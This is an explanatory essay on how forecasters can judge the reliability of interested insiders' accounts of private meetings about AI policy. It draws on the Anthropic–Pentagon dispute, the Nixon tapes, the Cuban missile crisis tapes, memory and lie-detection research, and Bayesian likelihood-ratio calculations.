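# How to weigh partisan insiders' accounts of private meetings when forecasting AI policy

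## What is an insider account, and what can it tell a forecaster?

An insider account is a report of a private meeting or negotiation by someone who was there, or who heard about it from someone who was. Much of what the public knows about how governments make AI policy comes from such accounts, given by former officials on podcasts or by unnamed people to reporters. Forecasters, who put numerical probabilities on future events, use these accounts because they are often the only early news of what a government is considering. But people who attend such meetings usually have a stake in which version becomes public.

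An interested party is a speaker who gains or loses money, office, legal standing or reputation depending on whether others believe the account. This is common, and the term is not an accusation. Ben Buchanan, a special adviser on AI in the Biden White House, appeared on the *Ezra Klein Show*, a New York Times podcast, in March 2025. That month the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2025), in *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*, described him as trying to persuade journalists and policymakers that transformative AI would probably arrive before 2030. Late that year, in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, Buchanan disclosed that he does some advising for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and for other AI and cybersecurity firms. Dean Ball was the organizing author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which made more than 90 recommendations to federal agencies. He had left the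 White House only a couple of weeks before he described that work to an interviewer, who was a friend, in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*. Buchanan therefore had an interest in his clients and his record in office, and Ball in his plan's reputation, though these interests don't make any particular statement of theirs false.

Corroboration is support for an account from evidence that does not derive from the same speaker, which rules out more evidence than one might expect. On 24 February 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, met Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War (the Trump administration's title for the defense secretary). Hegseth wanted the military to be able to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic wanted to keep two contractual limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to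 back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reported the same day that Hegseth had set a deadline and threatened either to declare the company a "supply chain risk" or to invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel firms to supply what it needs for national defense. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, later gave a federal court the same version.

The match between Heck's account and Axios's may be very weak evidence, since the reporters could have got their story from someone at Anthropic too. A better reason to believe Heck is that the government did not dispute her description, as the judge noted in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), even though it had its own people at the meeting and was fighting Anthropic in that court.

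A contemporaneous record is an email, note, recording or document made at the time of the event. It is valuable because whoever made it did not yet know the outcome, but it can still be partisan. On 2 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the talks, wrote a memo describing Anthropic as an "unacceptable national security threat". On the morning of 4 March he emailed Amodei about the draft contract: "I think we are very close here." The judge found the two difficult to reconcile. Michael presumably wrote the memo to justify a decision and the email to close a deal, and a reader who saw only one of them would have been misled.

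### What a wrong account costs the speaker

Podcast guests face little pressure to be accurate. They are not under oath, the host has often invited them because the two get on, and the main penalty for error is embarrassment in front of other people who were there. Only Joe Rogan was there to question the investor Marc Andreessen when he spoke of officials planning "full government control", in Grabien's *Marc Andreessen on How the Biden Administration Wanted To Control AI*. Podcasts are still useful because they are long, and an hour of talk contains many details that somebody else can check. Speakers also sometimes leave things out for good reasons. Ball would not name the person who had advised him to visit agencies in person, because that conversation had been private.

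Admissions on a podcast need some care too. Buchanan conceded that his team should have restricted high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, sooner and should have used a different technical threshold in its first chip export controls. He argued throughout that the controls should have been stronger, so the admission also helps his argument and is not purely a statement against interest. Some interests become visible only later. In March 2026 Ball and ChinaTalk both joined a brief on Anthropic's side in its suit against the Department of War, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

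A memoirist probably risks somewhat more by misreporting a meeting, since the text is fixed and rivals who attended can publish their own accounts. For a forecaster, a memoir's main defect is that it usually comes out after the decision it describes, so it is more useful for learning how such decisions tend to go.

Someone who briefs a reporter anonymously faces almost no public consequences for lying. The reporter may drop a source who lies, but readers cannot see that penalty or judge how serious it is. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026), a Washington Post story, an unnamed defense official described a meeting the month before. Officials had asked whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a missile heading for the United States, and by this account Amodei's answer amounted to "You could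 call us and we'd work it out". An Anthropic spokesperson called the account "patently false". Neither side gave readers a document to support its version.

Michael later made a similar claim under his own name. In a declaration of 24 March he told the court that at a meeting on 4 December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of their limits. The unnamed official's meeting would have been in January. There may have been two such conversations, or one that somebody misdated. Only Michael's account can be checked, because it comes with a name and a specific date.

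An official readout, the summary of a meeting that one of the parties issues, carries an institution's name, and the other party can contradict it. Making things up is therefore risky, and selective reporting is probably the more common fault. After President Trump received President Xi Jinping in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced that the two had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported in its headline that Xi urged safeguards at the same summit while Trump resisted curbs. Both accounts can be true, but a forecaster who had only the White House's version would have missed a disagreement.

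Lying in a sworn declaration is riskier than lying through other channels. Under *28 U.S. Code § 1746*, a signed and dated written statement made under penalty of perjury has the same force as an affidavit, and prosecutors can charge a false one as perjury, according to the Department of Justice's *Perjury Cases*. The other side's lawyers will also look for emails that contradict it. But an oath is a much better check on a witness's report of what was said than on his interpretation of it. Michael's memo had accused Anthropic of demanding an "approval role in the operational decision chain", and he explained that phrase in his declaration about phone calls. The judge found no evidence in the record that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operations beyond its usage policies. Someone may well have made the remark about calling, but the memo's interpretation of it would still be a stretch.

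### From words to policy

A reader who bases a forecast on an insider account has to accept three claims, any one of which can be false even if the other two are true.

1. Speech: the words were said.
2. Intent: the words showed what the decision-maker intended.
3. Outcome: the intention became policy by a given date.

Arguments about insider accounts are mostly about whether someone is lying about what was said, but forecasts tend to go wrong at a later step, when the forecaster infers from what was said to what will happen. On 4 March, Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, wrote in an email that a deal with Anthropic was "very close." Anyone who told a reporter that morning that he thought so would have been quoting him exactly. Anthropic received its formal designation as a supply chain risk the same day, in a letter dated 3 March, and the two sides ended up in court. The accurate quotation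 would have misled anyone forecasting whether they would sign a contract that month.

Intent is hard to judge, partly because people in negotiations say things for effect and partly because the speaker may not be the decision-maker. Ball recalled that the office that vets White House staff asks candidates to predict what position the president would take on subjects they have never discussed with him. Staff who are good at this will talk fluently about what the president wants, and some of what they say will be inference. A listener who hears "the president wants this" should find out whether the speaker heard it from the president.

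Buchanan's own expectations about outcomes were wrong. He told ChinaTalk he had once imagined that somebody, maybe the president, "just makes a decision and then it all happens". He and a few colleagues arrived at the White House in 2021 already convinced that the United States should restrict China's access to advanced chips. Senior officials were willing to hear them out, but the government still didn't act until 2022, and the limits on high-bandwidth memory came a couple of years after that. If one of them had leaked the plan in mid-2021, the leak would have been accurate about what was said and intended, but a forecaster who took it to mean controls by December would have been wrong. Ball said the provisions of executive orders that get carried out are the ones with deadlines, and that an event at which the president will speak works even better. His experience suggests that an account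 mentioning such a date is more useful to a forecaster than one that conveys only enthusiasm.

### What a policy forecast is

A policy forecast assigns a probability to a question with a date in it, as in "There is a 70 percent chance that the Department of War designates Anthropic a supply chain risk by 28 February 2026." It also needs resolution criteria, the written rule that decides whether the answer is yes or no. "The Pentagon will get tough with Anthropic" is not a forecast, because nobody could ever show it to be wrong.

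The resolution rule matters more than newcomers expect. Hegseth announced on X on 27 February that he was directing the department to make the designation, but he signed the formal determination on 3 March. The question above therefore resolves yes if a public announcement counts and no if it takes a signed determination. A question about whether the designation "stands" would also need a very careful rule because of the court rulings. On 27 August the district court held the designation unlawful, but on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the government's action under a different statute. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in November.

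Before considering an insider's account, a forecaster looks for a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened in the past. Suppose, with invented numbers, that defense secretaries had threatened contractors in this way ten times and followed through on three. The forecaster would start at 30 percent, then raise or lower that figure based on the account's likelihood ratio (how much more probable the account is if the claim is true than if it is false). Deciding which events are similar takes judgment. This defense secretary may have followed through on threats much more or less often than defense secretaries in general, and AI policy is so new that there are few close comparisons.

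The usual measure of how well someone forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, where an event that happens counts as 1 and one that does not counts as 0. Lower is better. Picture a forecaster on the evening of 24 February who believes every word about Hegseth's two threats, and who gives 80 percent to a designation by the end of March and 10 percent to an invocation of the Defense Production Act. The designation came, and the judge's narrative of the following months contains no use of the Act, so:

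$$\frac{(0.8-1)^2+(0.1-0)^2}{2}=\frac{0.04+0.01}{2}=0.025$$

A second forecaster, who believes the account just as firmly but gives 50 percent to each threat, scores 0.25. The two agree about what was said in the room, so the difference in their scores comes entirely from their judgments about intent and outcome. Knowing that experts disagreed about whether the Act could even apply would have helped with those judgments. Two questions are far too few to separate skill from luck.

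### Why AI policy leans on people who were in the room

AI policy in the United States has been harder for forecasters to follow from the published record alone than some other subjects, partly because so few people make it. Buchanan names himself and four colleagues in the group that pushed for the chip controls. Ball says he personally drafted the Action Plan for most of the process, and that what mattered inside the White House was who was in the room and who knew about an issue at all.

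Those few people also have reasons to keep information from others. Ball estimated that by late April 2025 the Action Plan was about 75 percent similar to the published version, and about two and a half months of work with the agencies followed. For most of that time, each agency saw only the passages that concerned it, an arrangement Ball chose partly to reduce the risk of a leak. He also described officials classifying a policy process to limit who could attend. So in late April, only a handful of people could have told a forecaster most of what the plan would contain.

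Insider accounts can also reach a forecaster sooner than official documents. Trump used a social media post on a Friday afternoon to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and agencies began cutting off access that day. The four-page memo that gave the government's whole rationale is dated the following Monday, and the government did not disclose it even to Anthropic until after the company sued on 9 March. A forecaster who waited for that memo would have been at least ten days late, while one who took the Axios report seriously had three days' warning.

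Forecasters depend less on insider accounts where the law forces officials to work in public. A bill in Congress leaves a trail of drafts and votes, and even the Action Plan began with a request for comments that drew a little over 10,000 replies. Forecasters depend on these accounts most where one official can act by letter, order or post.

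## How accurately do people report private conversations, and can listeners spot false reports?

Readers can seldom check an insider's account against the meeting itself, because few private meetings are recorded. Two exceptions are the meetings John F. Kennedy secretly taped with his advisers during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and the Oval Office conversations Richard Nixon secretly taped a decade later. One participant later described the Kennedy meetings in a memoir, and another described the Nixon conversations under oath, so scholars can compare their accounts with the recordings.

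### John Dean and the Nixon tapes

John Dean was Nixon's White House counsel. After the Watergate burglary of June 1972, an illegal attempt to tap the Democratic Party's telephones on Nixon's behalf, his main task was to stop investigators from connecting the burglars to the White House. A year later he described dozens of meetings to a Senate committee, in a 245-page statement that he had prepared without notes or a diary. He explained that he had used newspaper clippings to recall what he was doing at the time. His account was so detailed that some writers called him "the human tape recorder". Not long afterwards the committee learned that Nixon had been secretly taping his White House conversations.

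*John Dean's Memory*, by the psychologist Ulric Neisser (1981), compares the testimony with transcripts of two of these meetings, the only two with an apparently unedited published text. One was on 15 September 1972. A grand jury had that day indicted the five burglars and two minor figures, Howard Hunt and Gordon Liddy, but nobody higher up, and Dean went in expecting praise. He testified that Nixon asked him to sit down, told him he had done a good job, and was pleased that the case had stopped with Liddy. Dean said he replied that others had done harder things, and warned that the matter might one day unravel.

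Neisser found that "hardly a word of Dean's account is true" for this opening part of the meeting. Nixon did compliment Dean much later, for "putting your fingers in the leaks", but Dean had forgotten that striking phrase. Dean had not given a warning either, and had told Nixon that "nothing is going to come crashing down to our surprise". He did remember a real exchange about somebody bugging Nixon's 1968 campaign, but he attributed to Nixon a reference to J. Edgar Hoover that Dean himself had made. Neisser thought Dean remembered the meeting as he had wanted it to go.

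Cross-examination did not expose Dean's errors. Senator Howard Baker kept asking for Nixon's exact language, and Dean at first admitted that he had only inferred Nixon's pleasure about Liddy. When pressed further, he claimed that one sentence of thanks was close to Nixon's exact words, and insisted that he himself had used the word "contained", which appears nowhere in the transcript. Neisser thought the questioning may have raised Dean's credibility overall. Podcast hosts who ask a guest "what did he actually say?" probably get invented quotations in the same way, from guests who are doing their best to answer.

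Dean recalled part of the other meeting, on 21 March 1973, much more accurately. He had asked for the meeting so that he could lay out the facts for Nixon, and for about an hour, alone with him, he delivered a report he had prepared in advance. His testimony about that hour was right in substance. It included his best-known line, about a cancer on the presidency, which he had planned beforehand and used more than once in the meeting. But he also told the senators he had warned that the cancer would kill the president, and he had not said that. After that hour, Bob Haldeman, Nixon's chief of staff, joined them for about 45 minutes, a part of the meeting that Dean barely mentioned in his testimony.

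During the same meeting Nixon said repeatedly that he could get a million dollars to pay the convicted burglars, who were blackmailing the White House. Dean remembered this but dated it to 13 March, eight days earlier. He told the committee that he could "very vividly recall" Nixon rolling back his chair and leaning over to Haldeman to say it. The transcript for 13 March contains no such remark.

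Yet Dean was right about what mattered most. There was a cover-up, Nixon knew about it, and he was willing to pay to keep it going. Courts later sent the most senior members of the White House staff to prison for what Dean said they had done. Neisser coined the word "repisodic" for memories like Dean's, which feel like the memory of one occasion but represent a series of occasions. Dean remembered the million dollars because Nixon mentioned it so often, and his own cancer metaphor because he had rehearsed it. He was much less likely to remember a remark that somebody made only once.

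Neisser examined only two meetings out of dozens, and he guessed that Dean, who was ambitious and self-absorbed, reconstructed more than most people would. Still, Dean's testimony in June 1973 would have helped a forecaster estimate whether Nixon was involved, but it would have been a poor guide to what Nixon said on a particular day.

### Robert Kennedy's memoir and the missile crisis tapes

*Thirteen Days*, Robert Kennedy's account of the Cuban missile crisis, came out in 1969, the year after his death. He was attorney general during the crisis and a member of ExComm, the advisers who met with his brother, the president, throughout it. The historian Sheldon Stern, the first person outside ExComm to hear the tapes of those meetings, checked the memoir against them point by point in History News Network's *The Cuban Missile Crisis ExComm Meetings*.

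Kennedy wrote that he had supported a naval blockade of Cuba over an attack. On the tapes, he keeps pressing for an invasion after the date in question and revives the idea of bombing the missile sites late in the second week. He wrote that Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, frequently could not attend, but Rusk was at 19 of the 20 recorded meetings and was the only member who openly challenged Kennedy's hawkish proposals. Kennedy also wrote that the advisers had spent more time in the first five days on the morality of a surprise attack than on any other matter. He raised the issue on tape, but it did not dominate the discussion.

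An accurate quotation caused some of the trouble. Arthur Schlesinger, Kennedy's biographer, found in Kennedy's private papers a remark from the first day, that bombing would "kill an awful lot of people", and concluded that Kennedy had been a dove from the start. Kennedy did say this, but on the tape he is complaining that bombing would be too weak a response, and he wants a full invasion instead. Someone who checked only the wording would have confirmed the quotation and still believed the opposite of what Kennedy meant.

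Dean got the particulars wrong but the general situation right, whereas Robert Kennedy misrepresented who had wanted what, a central part of the general situation. Forgetting may explain a little of this, but Stern suspects that Kennedy used the tapes selectively to shape his own place in history. The memoir's draft was probably meant for his brother's 1964 re-election campaign, and Robert Kennedy himself ran for the Senate that year. According to one story, the White House aide Kenneth O'Donnell read a version and remarked, "I thought your brother was president during the missile crisis," and Kennedy replied, "He's not running, and I am." In another version of the story, he says "Jack wouldn't mind." The story is also an insider account, which Stern heard from a former White House staff member in 2011.

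Some of the distortion protected a state secret. Robert Kennedy claimed credit for suggesting that the United States ignore a Soviet demand to trade missiles in Cuba for American missiles in Turkey, and answer an earlier, easier letter instead. That story originally concealed that the president had secretly accepted the trade. Memoirs can therefore mislead even readers who want only general lessons about how governments decide. Anyone who used *Thirteen Days* to estimate how often leaders make quiet concessions in a crisis would have wrongly counted this case as one without a concession.

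Historians still disagree about Robert Kennedy. Stern, in *The Cuban Missile Crisis in American Memory*, rejects Kennedy's portrayal of himself as a dove, while Michael Dobbs, who wrote a history of the crisis, thinks he was a chastened man by 27 October. The tapes settle Rusk's attendance, but they can't settle what Kennedy felt or what he said in unrecorded conversations.

### What people remember in experiments

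Dean and Kennedy both had a great deal at stake. To measure how well ordinary people remember conversations, psychologists record volunteers talking and later ask them to recall what was said. They divide the recorded conversation into "idea units", the smallest pieces that have their own meaning, and count how many the volunteers recall.

Brown-Schmidt, Jaeger and colleagues (2024), in *Remembering conversation in group settings*, studied 20 groups of three young adults. Two of the three talked for five minutes while the third sat about four feet away playing chess on a laptop, then they swapped places until every pair had talked. After a 20-minute video about astrophysics, the researchers surprised them with a test that asked them to write down everything they could remember. People recalled 30 percent of the ideas they had voiced themselves, 23 percent of what a partner had said to them,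 and 12 percent of what they had merely overheard. The best recall by anyone who took part in a conversation was 44 percent, after less than an hour.

What people did recall was about 95 percent accurate in gist, but not necessarily word for word. One participant who had said "Oh damn" later reported saying "Oh that's dope", which rightly counted as a correct recollection even though the quotation was wrong. The 95 percent also leaves out commentary, meaning the writers' own thoughts and inferences, which made up about 15 percent of everything people wrote. A coder with a transcript can set those remarks aside, but a podcast listener has no such way to separate a guest's inferences from the guest's memories.

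The results for overhearers are relevant to a common kind of insider, the aide who sits by the wall and half listens to a meeting. The overhearers were nearly as accurate as the talkers about what somebody had said, but they named the wrong speaker for 10 percent of the ideas they recalled correctly, compared with about 4 percent for the talkers. That is a serious weakness when the forecast depends on whether the president or a deputy made the remark. An attentive aide might do better, since the overhearers had a chess game to distract them and nobody had told them to expect anything important.

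Accuracy can be lower, even in a laboratory. Brown-Schmidt and colleagues cite a 1979 experiment by Michael Ross and Fiore Sicoly in which, after three or four days, people recalled 5.6 percent of their own contributions and 2.6 percent of their partner's. Only 56 percent of the statements they attributed to their partner were accurate. The rest were often things they had read before the conversation or had inferred. Officials typically read a briefing paper before a meeting and leave with a view of what the other side really wants, so both errors should be common among them.

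Taking notes right after a conversation helps people remember it, but only modestly. James Comey, the FBI director whom Trump fired in 2017, wrote up his private meetings with the president as they happened, and *MEMCONS*, an experiment that Sarah Brown-Schmidt led at Vanderbilt University, tested that practice. Twenty-one pairs of people talked, and one member of each pair wrote a memorandum immediately afterwards. The memoranda contained 24 percent of the conversation's ideas and were 91 percent accurate. A week later, the note-takers could recall 18 percent of the conversation aloud and their partners 13 percent, with equal accuracy. These figures come from Somers' *Brown-Schmidt's study shows benefits, limits of contemporaneous notetaking on memory for conversation*.

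The note-takers recalled 46 percent of the ideas they had written down and only 9 percent of the rest. Some of that gap must arise because people write down what struck them, which they would have remembered anyway. Still, notes don't fade as memories do. But the note-takers left out about three quarters of the conversation, so a remark's absence from somebody's notes is weak evidence that it wasn't made. And since roughly one noted idea in eleven was wrong within minutes, a memorandum is less reliable for exact wording than an email, such as the one in which Michael told Amodei that the Pentagon deal was close.

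After a week, both partners accurately recalled only 4.7 percent of the ideas in their conversation. In the groups of three, all three people recalled just 2.9 percent, even after a much shorter wait. So if one person reports a remark from a meeting and another attendee doesn't remember it, that is very weak evidence against the report, because this is normal even when both are honest. A flat denial that anyone made the remark is stronger evidence, but probably weaker than newspaper readers tend to assume.

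Agreement between attendees is stronger evidence. In the groups of three, the two people talking both recalled the same 12 percent or so of the ideas, compared with about 7 percent if their memories had been unrelated (0.30 × 0.23). People tend to remember the same things, so if two attendees recall the same remark without having compared notes, that is good evidence that somebody made it. Agreement between former colleagues is weaker evidence because they usually have compared notes.

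None of these experiments covers a delay of years, and none of the volunteers had a reputation to protect. A guest who quotes a minister's words from three years ago has probably also told the story many times. Dean began one answer to Baker with "As I tried to describe in my statement", which suggests he was by then remembering his own testimony. Hearing a guest repeat the same quotation in several interviews therefore shows that the guest has a settled version, but it is almost no further evidence that the minister said it. It is safest to treat the quoted words as the guest's summary of what the minister seemed to mean.

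### Can listeners tell when someone is lying?

A careful listener might hope to notice some strain in a person who is lying, but a person who misremembers believes the account and has nothing to hide. Dean seems to have been sincere about the 15 September meeting, so watching his face would not have revealed that Nixon never said the things Dean reported.

Listeners are poor at spotting deliberate lies. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged, without training or equipment, whether strangers were lying. They were right 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They recognised 61 percent of the truths and 47 percent of the lies, because people tend to believe what they hear.

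Those two figures give a likelihood ratio for a sincere manner. Judges accepted 61 percent of true statements and 53 percent of false ones, so:

$$\frac{P(\text{seems honest}\mid\text{truth})}{P(\text{seems honest}\mid\text{lie})}=\frac{0.61}{0.53}\approx 1.15$$

A listener who thought an account was 50 percent likely to be honest, and then found the speaker convincing, should raise that estimate to about 53.5 percent. A listener who started at 70 percent should move to about 73 percent. Most people surely move much further than that after listening to an hour of friendly conversation.

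For guests on political podcasts, a speaker's manner may be an even weaker guide to honesty. Bond and DePaulo found that people look more deceptive when they are motivated to be believed. They explain much of the research by a double standard in which people picture a liar as anxious and ashamed, but think of their own lies as small and practical and feel little shame about them. An honest official whose career depends on the story may therefore sound shifty, while one who is comfortable with a convenient falsehood may sound honest.

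Some people look honest whether or not they are lying. Science News' *Lie defectives* reported that Bond and DePaulo's later analysis found listeners more often believed liars who came across as credible than truth-tellers who did not. Bond said these judgments "depend more on the liar than the judge". *It's the deceiver, not the receiver* found a similar result with German participants. Judges averaged 55.7 percent accuracy, and the tests could not reliably tell good judges from bad ones, though some speakers were consistently easier to read than others. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), which pooled studies of the cues people use, found that judgments of deception correlated strongly with an impression of incompetence (0.59). Podcasts book articulate guests who know their subject, and listeners are less likely to suspect people who give that impression.

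An experienced interviewer offers little protection against false reports. In Bond and DePaulo's data, people whose work involves detecting lies judged correctly 54.51 percent of the time and novices 53.31 percent, according to *The effect of statement type and repetition on deception detection*. Hosts are also at a disadvantage because people tend to think whoever they are talking to is honest. A forecaster can ignore a host's later claim that the guest was obviously telling the truth.

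Listeners may do better than this if they judge a statement only by its detail. *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection* (Verschuere, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports nine studies with true and false statements, including written alibis and live interviews. People who relied on intuition did no better than chance. People told to consider only how detailed a statement was, or how many of its details could be verified, did clearly better. In two of the studies, these ratings classified 65 to 70 percent of the statements correctly, against 50 to 52 percent for intuition. In a live test, four interviewers scored 44 people for detail from 0 to 10, accepted any account that scored six or more, and were right 79 percent of the time. They accepted 91 percent of the truths and 33 percent of the lies, so true accounts were about 2.8 times as likely to pass as false ones. Passing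 that test was therefore far better evidence of truth than a sincere manner, though 44 people is a small sample.

Zickfeld and Elbæk (2025), in *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"*, repeated part of this with 549 people. Those who judged detail alone were right 67 percent of the time with a fixed cut-off and 62.4 percent without one, against 64.2 percent for those who weighed detail together with three other cues. The advantage of using a single cue therefore looks small and depends on having a firm rule. All three groups beat the usual 54 percent, which is some support for judging content and ignoring demeanour.

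This finding may not apply well to insiders. The liars in these studies had little time to prepare, while a former official may have had years. Someone who attended a meeting can also invent a remark while accurately describing the room and who was there. Nor does detail rule out honest error. Dean's memory of the rolling chair was as vivid as anything in his testimony, but he attached it to the wrong day. The emphasis on verifiable details is probably the more useful part of the finding, because other people can check them.

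### Which parts of an account deserve trust

Suppose a former official says on a podcast in 2026 that the national security adviser told her in April 2024 "we will never let these models leave the country", and that she talked him out of putting it in writing.

The most credible part of the insider's account is that the White House was discussing limits on the export of AI models. If she worked on the subject for months, she could hardly be wrong about that, just as Dean could hardly have been wrong that there was a cover-up. Her claim that the adviser was generally hostile to exports is also credible if she saw this in many meetings. If she wrote a note that evening, the substance of the remark deserves a good deal of trust too, though a motive to slant it would be a separate reason to trust it less.

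Without a note, her memory of "April" is shaky, and her memory of "never" is shakier. She may remember the remark because it was startling, and Brown-Schmidt and colleagues allow that surprising statements may be remembered better than the small talk in their experiment. But Dean forgot the most colourful thing Nixon said to him on 15 September. Her claim that she talked the adviser round should get almost no weight until somebody else supports it, because Dean and Kennedy both made their worst errors about themselves. Repeating such a claim doesn't make it more reliable, since Kennedy's memoir returns often to the restraint he wrongly credited himself with.

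Unfortunately, the month and the word "never" would change a forecast most. An eight-day error like Dean's would be enough to change the answer from yes to no. A forecaster can take from her account that the issue was under discussion and which way the adviser leaned, but should look elsewhere for the timing. An interviewer could help by asking her when she first wrote the remark down, without pressing her for the exact words.

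## How much should an interested party's account change a belief?

A listener who cannot judge honesty from a speaker's manner can still ask how likely this person was to tell the story if it is true, and how likely if it is false. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, turns those two answers into a change of belief. It is simplest in odds, where a probability of 10 percent becomes odds of 1 to 9:

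$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\neg H\mid E)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \neg H)}$$

H is the claim, for instance that a minister made a certain promise in private, and E is this particular speaker's report of it. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the odds of H before the report by this ratio gives the odds after it. A ratio above 1 raises belief in the claim, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged, as *Argument Content and Argument Source* (Hahn, Harris and Corner, 2009) explains.

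### A lobbyist and a clerk

Here is an invented case. A lobbyist says on a podcast that a minister privately promised to drop a bill requiring licences for AI models. Before hearing this, a forecaster thought such a promise 10 percent likely. The lobbyist's clients gain if people think the bill is dead, so the forecaster guesses that he would tell the story 60 percent of the time if it were true and 20 percent of the time if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 3:

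$$\frac{1}{9}\times\frac{0.60}{0.20}=\frac{3}{9}$$

Odds of 3 to 9 are a probability of 25 percent. A retired clerk with nothing to gain might also tell the story 60 percent of the time if it were true, but only 2 percent of the time if it were false. If the story came from the clerk, the ratio would be 30, the odds would be 30 to 9, and the probability would be about 77 percent. Both figures are probabilities that the minister made the promise. The probability that the bill will die needs a separate estimate.

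The lobbyist and the clerk are equally likely to pass on a true story. The entire gap between 25 and 77 percent comes from how often each would tell a false one, so that rate is the number worth debating, though nobody knows it. If the lobbyist would tell the false story 10 percent of the time, the probability that his story is true is 40 percent, and if he would tell it 40 percent of the time, the probability is 14 percent. His rate has to cover honest mistakes, such as hearing a polite remark as a promise, as well as lies. The clerk's 2 percent is probably too low for any claim about exact words, given how often people in the memory experiments got those wrong.

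The forecaster's starting probability matters just as much as the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 3 raises a starting probability of 50 percent to 75 percent, but raises one of 1 percent to only about 3 percent. Two people who hear the same podcast and agree about the guest's honesty can therefore still disagree about whether the story is true, because they started with different probabilities.

Doubts about a witness limit how much his testimony can change a listener's belief, however striking it is. Hahn and colleagues plotted the belief of a listener who starts at 50 percent on a claim and thinks the source 60 percent likely to be reliable. Belief levelled off short of certainty even as the reported evidence got stronger, up to a likelihood ratio of nearly ten trillion. To see why, suppose there is a 60 percent chance that a lobbyist reports whatever happened, and a 40 percent chance that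 he tells the convenient story regardless. He is then certain to tell that story if it is true and 40 percent likely to tell it if it is false, a ratio of 2.5, which takes the listener from 50 percent to 71. That ceiling is the same whether he says he overheard a remark or says he holds a signed letter, since a man who would invent the remark could invent the letter. It would no longer apply if he published the letter, because the listener wouldn't have to depend on his word.

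### Second accounts and repeats

If a second person with the same stake independently tells the same story, again with a ratio of 3, the forecaster's odds rise from 1:3 to 1:1, or from 25 to 50 percent. If the lobbyist repeats his story on another podcast, the forecaster should stay at 25 percent. Having told it once, he will tell it again whether or not it is true, so the repeat has a ratio of 1. A newspaper quoting the podcast, or a columnist relying on the newspaper, also adds no evidence.

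Repeats of a claim can be hard to recognise. In *How to Bounded Distrust*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI and the news, describes how Wikipedia's editors cite one outlet, journalists elsewhere rely on Wikipedia, and the editors eventually replace the original citation with those journalists' articles, after which nobody remembers who made the claim. Intelligence agencies made a serious error of this kind over Iraq's weapons.

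Most pairs of insiders' accounts are somewhere between independent and identical. The forecaster can handle this by working out the second speaker's ratio given that the first has already talked. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a colleague of the lobbyist has heard his version and would now repeat it 80 percent of the time if it is true and 60 percent if it is false. Her ratio is 1.33, so her account raises the forecaster's estimate from 25 percent to only 31 percent.

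An account should also change how much a listener trusts the person giving it. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann built a model in which a reliable source always reports the truth and an unreliable one answers as if by tossing a coin. In their example, a claim is 30 percent likely to be true and its source is 50 percent likely to be reliable. When the source asserts the claim, its probability rises to 56 percent, but the probability that the source is reliable drops to 38 percent, because unreliable sources are more likely to make surprising claims. If a second independent source agrees, the claim becomes 79 percent likely and trust in the first source recovers to 53 percent. A third raises these figures to 92 and 61 percent.

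Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020), in *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, tested whether ordinary people reason like this. They asked 100 volunteers how likely the British stock market was to crash within six months, then had three fictional economists say in turn that they were completely certain it would. Trust in the first economist fell after she spoke and rose again as the others agreed with her. When the volunteers then learned that all three had studied at the same school and subscribed to the same economic models, they lowered both their belief in the crash and their trust in the economists, and lowered them more if the school had a poor reputation. In a second experiment, people also adjusted sensibly when they learned that the economists shared a school but not how good it was. Two former officials from the same faction of the same White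 House are in much the same position as those economists, even if they have never discussed the meeting.

The volunteers were worse at choosing an initial estimate. The researchers had told them that, historically, a crash came in 5 percent of six-month periods, but their average estimate before hearing from any economist was 32 percent.

Agreement between opponents is usually stronger evidence than agreement between allies, because people with opposite interests seldom gain from the same falsehood. But as one reader of Mowshowitz's essay pointed out, a small terrorist group and the government fighting it may both want the group to look powerful. Similarly, an AI company trying to impress investors and an official seeking a budget to guard against its models might both exaggerate what the models can do.

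### Which stories reach the public

So far the forecaster has been listening to one known person. In practice a story usually arrives because somebody, somewhere, chose to tell it, and an editor or host thought it worth passing on. Suppose 20 people were in a position to tell a particular false story about a minister, and each had only a 5 percent chance of doing so. The chance that at least one of them does is:

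$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 0.64$$

An insider's account is much weaker evidence when any of 20 people could have supplied it. Suppose each of them, independently, would tell the story 60 percent of the time if it is true and 5 percent of the time if it is false. At least one of them is then almost certain to tell it if it is true, but there is also a 64 percent chance that someone will if it is false. A reader who knows only that "someone who was there" told the story therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.6, and should go from 10 percent to about 15. If the reader had picked one of the 20 in advance and heard the same story from that person, the ratio would have been 12, and the reader should have gone to 57 percent.

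Other insiders' silence is also evidence. If a dozen insiders would have come forward had the story been true, and only one has, that lone account counts against the story. This holds only if the others were free to talk and the reader would have heard them, which is often doubtful when the meeting was secret.

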